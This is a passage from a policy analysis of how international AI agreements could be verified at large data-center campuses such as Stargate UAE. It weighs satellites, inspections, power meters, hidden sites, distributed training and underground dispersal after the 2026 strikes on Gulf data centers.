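| Customer contracts | Exclusive use of a building for months | Guaranteed response times | Moderate, but rarely public |
| Chip type | Little, since training chips also serve models | Chips that can only do inference | Low for general-purpose chips |
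| Links between buildings | Very high capacity joining most of the chips | Fast links only within small groups | Fairly high, but hard to see |
| Links to other cities | Capacity far beyond what customers need | Modest capacity | Low to moderate |
| Daily load | Flat for weeks | Daily and weekly cycles | Moderate, but needs meter data |

### What Stargate UAE is likely to do

The partners in Stargate UAE describe it as both a source of services for the region and a site for frontier computing, meaning work on the most advanced models. These descriptions are compatible, and neither commits the operator to a particular use.

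The size of the first 200 MW doesn't rule out training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, according to Mughees and colleagues, and the first 200 MW could have about 15 times that computing capacity if it gets GB200-class chips. OpenAI, the probable user, both trains and serves models. Details of the network between the two buildings would help show whether they can work on one job, but there is no good public evidence on it.

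The best guess is a mixture of training and inference, with inference taking the larger share at first. The official emphasis on regional service suggests this, and OpenAI has American campuses, including Abilene, for its largest training runs. The threat of attack may also favor inference, since a company can redirect requests to another site within seconds, whereas losing part of a cluster interrupts a synchronized training run. But these reasons are weak, and even an inference-heavy campus could contribute to training through reinforcement learning. A report that OpenAI had trained a major model there, or a tender for very fast links to another campus, should change the estimate considerably.

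Nobody can test the guess against the campus's power use yet, because the first two buildings are only entering commissioning. This is a good time to install a meter, since readings taken before the servers start would show which recurring patterns in power use come from the cooling and power equipment.

### What requires access to the site

Satellite images and public documents can show that a campus has the capacity for a large training run, but not whether it is carrying one out. The table lists what an inspector would need to answer each part of the question.

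| Question | Evidence needed | Whose cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large synchronized job running? | A trusted meter taking at least two readings a second | The utility or the operator |
| Is the job training, or inference that runs in step? | Job records, with checks on the code or the chips | The operator |
| How much of the computing went into training? | Chip-hours for every job, compared with the site's energy use | The operator |
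| Did the site's output help train a model? | Records of where the output went | The AI developer |
| Was the site part of a run shared with others? | Network records, or matching power readings from each site | The operators of all the sites |

A meter alone is enough for only the first of these, and only if nothing smooths the load. For the others, the operator's records need independent checks, because an operator that broke an agreement could also falsify its logs. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to code, which would let them record what known jobs look like on the site's own equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats power meters as one part of a wider system that also includes monitoring data traffic between chips and interviewing staff, and it gives satellite images only a supporting role.

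## Whether a few very large sites make verification easier

Meters, job records and network logs all require access to a site, so an agreement that relied on them would be easier to run if there were only a few sites to visit. Gigawatt campuses therefore generally make it easier to verify what happens at the campuses themselves. They help much less with verifying that a whole country is complying, because a government that wanted to break the agreement could do so somewhere other than the monitored campus.

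### The case for large sites

A large campus gives early warning. If a campus takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, someone checking free satellite images every month should see the ground being cleared long before the first chip runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that detecting a banned training run after developers have finished and copied the model provides information but comes too late to be a warning. The paper considers large training runs reasonable to monitor because they need many chips and a lot of power, and leave evidence before the model is complete. A government that put chips in an existing warehouse would give much less notice.

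Large sites also involve more people who might talk. More than 5,000 people were working on the Abu Dhabi campus in December 2025. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling an outsider about a secret site, the chance that at least one would tell would be over 99%. For a crew of 50, it would be about 5%. The real odds are unknown, and a builder may know that a data center exists without knowing what it computes. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but they can't say how effective the programs would be, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

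If there were only a few sites, inspectors could visit each one often. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent for data centers. The table applies that number to 5 GW of IT power, using the earlier estimate of computing per megawatt for GB200-class chips.

| Number of sites | IT power of each | Computing capacity of each | Time between visits to the same site |
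|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 GW | 6 million H100e | 20 days |
| 5 | 1 GW | 1.2 million H100e | 3 months |
| 50 | 100 MW | 121,000 H100e | 2.8 years |
| 500 | 10 MW | 12,000 H100e | 28 years |

Enforcement is simpler too, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that if export controls keep AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree to monitoring. The Gulf campuses make verification harder in this respect, because they put a lot of computing into two more countries whose consent inspectors would need. But the United States has leverage over both because they want American chips. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips and other US technology.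 The United States could presumably ask for inspections as well.

### How a small site blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, made with 70% confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. This is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. A 10 MW AI data center could therefore pass for one of several hundred ordinary ones. A gigawatt campus would draw 100 times as much power, and very few other sites would be that large.

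Very large sites are also easier to distinguish from some other heavy electricity users. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest draw up to 500 MW. An observer with only electricity records could mistake a 100 MW AI data center for a mine, but a gigawatt load would be twice that of the largest mines, though it could still be a smelter.

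Cooling equipment also becomes more ordinary as sites get smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the estimated numbers of data centers.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears in the United States | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones | 335 to 1,325 |
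| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43% of commercial buildings have similar units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100e could fit in about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find sites of that size, mainly because a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would be unusual. They also rely on tests of an image classifier, software that judges whether a picture shows a data center. It recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW and none below that size.

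This result is little help in estimating how many false alarms a national search would produce. If a country had 20,000 large buildings and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 200 false alarms to check. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e boundary is based on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

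The boundary may be higher in the Gulf, where a 10 MW site is more likely to use air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or shopping mall. Gulf cities also have district cooling plants, which send chilled water to neighborhoods. A plant rated at 20,000 tons of refrigeration removes about 70 MW of heat, as much as a fairly large data center. Analysts looking for unusual cooling would need a list of these plants to rule them out.

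### What a list of known sites leaves out

Watching a known campus, however closely, does not reveal computing elsewhere. Epoch AI's database, the best public list, misses many sites under 100 MW and covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The missing share is between 21% and 70%, with 90% confidence.

Most of this missing capacity is probably not secret, and a government with an intelligence service would know of many sites that Epoch doesn't list. But the gap shows how incomplete a careful public search can be even when most operators aren't trying to hide their sites.

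Epoch AI can estimate how much computing capacity is missing from its database by comparing the database with records of chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same idea to put an upper limit on how much a government could hide. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in their figures, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

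A million chips is about ten times as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold. Hiding them all in one place would be very hard, because they would need a gigawatt or more. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100e at one site. If each missing chip matched an H100, a million of them would fill 10 to 100 hidden sites of that size. With GB200-class chips, even a site with 100,000 H100e would need about 83 MW of IT power, nearly as much as the Ajman data center.

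At a very large declared campus, even a small percentage error in the chip count can leave many chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI forecasts that Stargate UAE will have 2.02 million H100e at its full gigawatt. If inspectors could account for only 99% of that, the missing 1% would be about 20,000 H100e, twice the amount at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite searches start to become unreliable. Chips have serial numbers, so a complete count is possible in principle. But operators constantly replace broken chips and ship them out for repair, and inspectors would have to track each one.

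### Finding one site or finding all of them

Suppose a country divides 5 GW among 50 sites of 100 MW, and a search has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chances of finding at least one and of finding all of them are:

At least one = 1 − 0.2⁵⁰, which is practically 100%

All 50 = 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000

On average the search would find 40 sites and miss 10, leaving 1 GW uncounted.

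If the agreement requires governments to declare every site, finding one undeclared site is enough to prove a breach, so the relevant figure is the near-certain chance of finding at least one. If the agreement caps a country's total computing, observers need a nearly complete count. A search would need a 99.8% chance of finding each site to have a 90% chance of finding all 50.

Observers can estimate the total number of sites, including any they haven't found, by comparing two searches. Suppose analysts find 40 sites in satellite images, and customs investigators find 40 through chip shipments. If 32 sites are on both lists, the image search found 80% of the sites on the customs list. If it also found 80% of all sites, the total is about 50. This works only if the two methods miss different sites. If a government keeps the same ten sites out of both the images and the customs records, each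 search will find the other 40, and the estimate will be 40 instead of 50.

Splitting a secret project into smaller sites doesn't necessarily reduce a government's risk that some part of it will be found. If a single undeclared 100 MW site has a 20% chance of escaping notice, fifty 2 MW sites would have a better chance of all escaping only if the search had less than about a 3% chance of finding each one. Satellites may well have less than that chance, since a 2 MW site looks ordinary, but informants or purchase records might not.

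These calculations assume that the chance of finding one site doesn't depend on whether the others are found. If there were a one-in-five chance that a government's way of hiding sites defeated all its rivals' search methods, the chance of finding nothing would be at least 20%, however many sites there were. Combining images, chip records and informants is therefore more useful than collecting three times as many images.

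### The attacks on Amazon and the UAE's new plan

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters. Six months later, Amazon said it could not reactivate some of its facilities in the two countries (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, Arab News, 2026).

Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers that it keeps apart so that a failure in one zone doesn't stop the others. After the Iranian strikes, it can't recover data that UAE customers kept only in one of the three zones there. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage across several zones in Bahrain effectively took the whole region offline. This implies wider damage in Bahrain than the single data center Reuters mentions. It also gives some support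 to dispersal, because UAE customers with copies in another zone could presumably still use them.

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for AI infrastructure soon after the attacks started. On September 11, Reuters reported, citing four of its six anonymous sources, that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of the single Abu Dhabi campus that the U.S. Department of Commerce had announced. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground. Two sources said that sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) describes one other affected project, Dubai's planned new main airport, parts of which may also go underground.

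Reuters couldn't determine how close the UAE was to a final plan. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and other standards. The reply neither confirms nor rules out the change.

Progress since then is compatible with the Reuters report. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean the whole 1 GW of Stargate UAE, so only the other 4 GW would move elsewhere. So Telecompaper's December report of mobilization for the next phase is not evidence that the UAE has dropped the idea of dispersal.

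### Visible to inspectors and exposed to attack

An inspector and an attacker both want to know where a site is and which buildings matter most. Making a campus easier to verify can therefore make it easier to attack. Iran's video of Stargate UAE suggests that secrecy wouldn't reliably protect a large campus anyway.

Moderate dispersal would reduce the danger without making verification much harder. If the UAE spread the remaining 4 GW over eight sites of 500 MW, losing one would remove an eighth of that capacity. Each site would still be 50 times the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. Observers would have to buy more images and inspectors would have to travel more, but neither should have trouble finding the sites, especially if the UAE declared them. If the same 4 GW were spread over 400 sites, satellite searches would be unreliable because each site would be only 10 MW.

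Building underground is a bigger problem for verification than building in several places. Wasil and colleagues list it among the ways to evade satellites, so an Emirati site built underground for protection could look the same from orbit as one built underground to break an agreement. The site would still need electricity and would have to release its heat somewhere, and the excavation would be hard to miss while it was under way. But observers couldn't measure the halls, and they might see too little of the cooling equipment to estimate capacity. (Putting data centers underwater is a less likely way to hide them, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance and the construction work at sea would be conspicuous.)

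A government may also give up more by declaring an underground site than by declaring a gigawatt campus in open desert, whose coordinates are hardly a secret. Secrecy about location and layout may be a large part of what protects a site inside a mountain. The government could share these details with an inspection body in confidence, but it would have to trust that body and every country whose inspectors worked for it.

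Access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Daley attributes this point to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. At a data center, an inspector checking the size of a training run might learn where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes building monitoring systems that report only what is relevant to compliance, and letting the inspected country check what they collected. He calls this a goal that nobody has yet shown to be achievable against a hostile state.

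A site's location can make inspection easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The Abu Dhabi campus is near an air base that hosts US troops, so Washington might object to Chinese inspectors there even if the data halls held nothing secret. Dispersed sites away from such bases could be easier to open to foreign inspectors. Moving military data to separate facilities could also help, since inspectors could enter the commercial halls without coming near it, but the military facilities would then be the hardest to inspect.

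### Rules about satellites in arms control

Arms control has long had rules for this kind of conflict. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, provided these complied with international law. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The promise about concealment didn't require either side to change its current construction practices.

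Governments could disagree about what counts as "deliberate." In the 1970s the United States put shelters over some of its Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather during construction. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view, and the United States eventually modified them. Blast-resistant concrete over a row of chillers would raise the same question of whether the concealment was deliberate. An AI agreement could address this in advance by letting governments protect their sites if they first notified the other parties and let inspectors see what would be covered.

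SALT II, a later US–Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers, could rely largely on national technical means because missile silos are large and fixed, and rarely look like anything else. Daley contrasts silos with biotechnology, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so a picture of one proves little. He places AI data centers somewhere between the two, since a campus is as easy to see as a field of silos but the chips inside, like a fermenter, have many uses.

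A country can sometimes make it easier for the other side to monitor it by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "Cooperative Technical Means" as a substitute for on-site nuclear inspections, which Russia opposes. For instance, a country would open its silo doors as a satellite passed over to show whether there were missiles inside. It could put codes on mobile launchers and bombers so that analysts could count them from space. It could also display the warheads on a missile. Satellite images wouldn't show whether these were real or decoys, but the display would set an upper limit on their number. The Federation accepts that these measures would leave some uncertainty, but argues that they would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would make cheating more expensive.

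The proposal is about nuclear weapons, but some of its ideas would carry over to data centers. An operator could paint a number on each hall and leave the cooling equipment in view. It could also shut down a hall it had declared unused and let a thermal satellite photograph the cold chillers at midnight. This would be convincing only if the chillers were warm in other pictures, and it would not show what the remaining halls were computing. It would also require a satellite whose images were available to every party.

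### What satellites and inspectors would each do

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly use satellites to find sites and inspectors to learn what is inside. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods into three groups by the cooperation they require. Working alone, a country can use satellites, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the host country's permission. Chips that report their own location or use need cooperation from the manufacturers.

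In that scheme, data-center inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs and look for tampering. Inspections and satellite images would also complement each other, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses images to check governments' declarations and plan its visits. If an image showed an undeclared building with suspicious cooling equipment, a challenge inspection could determine whether it was a data center. The chemical-weapons inspectorate already has the power to make such visits at short notice when a country is under suspicion.

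Scher and Thiergart shifted the emphasis from buildings to chips later that year. In their low-tech option, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart avoided starting from a list of data centers for practical reasons. A rule requiring countries to declare every site above 5 MW, for example, would cover some sites that run classified government networks and many that have no AI chips, since AI accounted for less than 20% of data-center power use at the time.

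In 2025, Baker and colleagues divided the problem into checking the computing that a country declares and making sure that there is no undeclared computing on a large scale. They proposed six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure power use and similar signals
4. Whistleblower programs
5. Interviews with staff
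6. National intelligence work

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the system. The technical layers still need a lot of research. Commercial satellite images would only supplement these layers, although a country's intelligence agencies would presumably use their own satellites as well.

Harack and colleagues also expect satellites to show only the broad outlines of a country's activity, such as how much it is investing in computing and power. Checking compliance with rules about the computations themselves would require cooperation.

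| Task | What satellites contribute | What inspectors or monitoring devices contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared sites | A first search, fairly reliable above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them | Challenge visits to suspicious buildings |
| Checking a declared site | Its location, stage of construction and approximate power capacity | The number and type of chips |
| Making sure that chips stay there | Very little | Cameras, seals and repeat counts |
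| Checking what the chips compute | Almost nothing | Logs, power and network readings, and repeats of declared jobs |

Concentrating chips at a few sites plays a surprisingly small part in these plans. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites. Only one, a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require countries to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities. Even that plan would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, so it could not rely on gigawatt campuses alone.

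The number of inspections would be a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, these figures reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. A few large AI sites would at least make such bargaining easier, because three visits a year would cover a much larger share of five campuses than of 500 buildings.

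### Training spread over several sites

The argument that concentration makes verification easier is strongest if a large training run has to take place at one large site, which was never strictly necessary. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Researchers have since looked for ways to train with slower connections between sites.

The main method is to exchange results less often. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of two bytes each, so that one full exchange is two terabytes. If the sites exchange results after every five-second step, each needs a connection of about 3.2 terabits a second. If they exchange results every 500 steps, each needs only 6.4 gigabits a second on average. That is only four times what it takes to send text to a million chatbot users, so an unusually fast link between cities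 would no longer be a dependable sign of shared training. Exchanging results less often can make training less efficient, and how much less efficient at the largest scale is a central question in the debate.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator splitting a 100,000-H100 training run among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellite searches to find reliably. They think a government willing to break an agreement could easily afford the extra cost of splitting the run, even if it were 30%. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which splitting costs almost nothing, and conclude that monitoring would have to cover small data centers too.

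This seriously weakens the case for watching only the largest campuses, but a government that secretly trains across 20 sites still risks being caught. If each site had only a 5% chance of discovery, and these chances were independent, rivals would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. They would then know of a breach, though perhaps not how large it was. The government would also need staff, chips and network connections at all 20 sites, which gives informants and customs investigators more to find.

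Distributed training matters for declared sites as well. If the UAE builds eight campuses instead of one, a limit on the computing at each campus would do little to restrict training, because all eight could train the same model. An agreement would have to limit the total computing or make operators show that the sites weren't working together. Other researchers have compared this way around a per-campus limit to splitting a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid reporting rules.

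The advantage of watching large sites may also shrink with time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needed all 242,000 H100e of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW today would need about 9,000 H100e in three years, and a site of that size could escape a satellite search. An agreement to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability would therefore require monitoring ever smaller sites. An agreement about the most advanced models of the day would be less affected, because whoever has the most computing can use the same improvements to train something better.

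Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden computing to fail before the other parts of an agreement. They think tracking new chips would hold up better, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden computing only once, when the agreement began. Chips a country had hidden before then would still be a danger, but they would age and fail, and the country could not secretly replace them.
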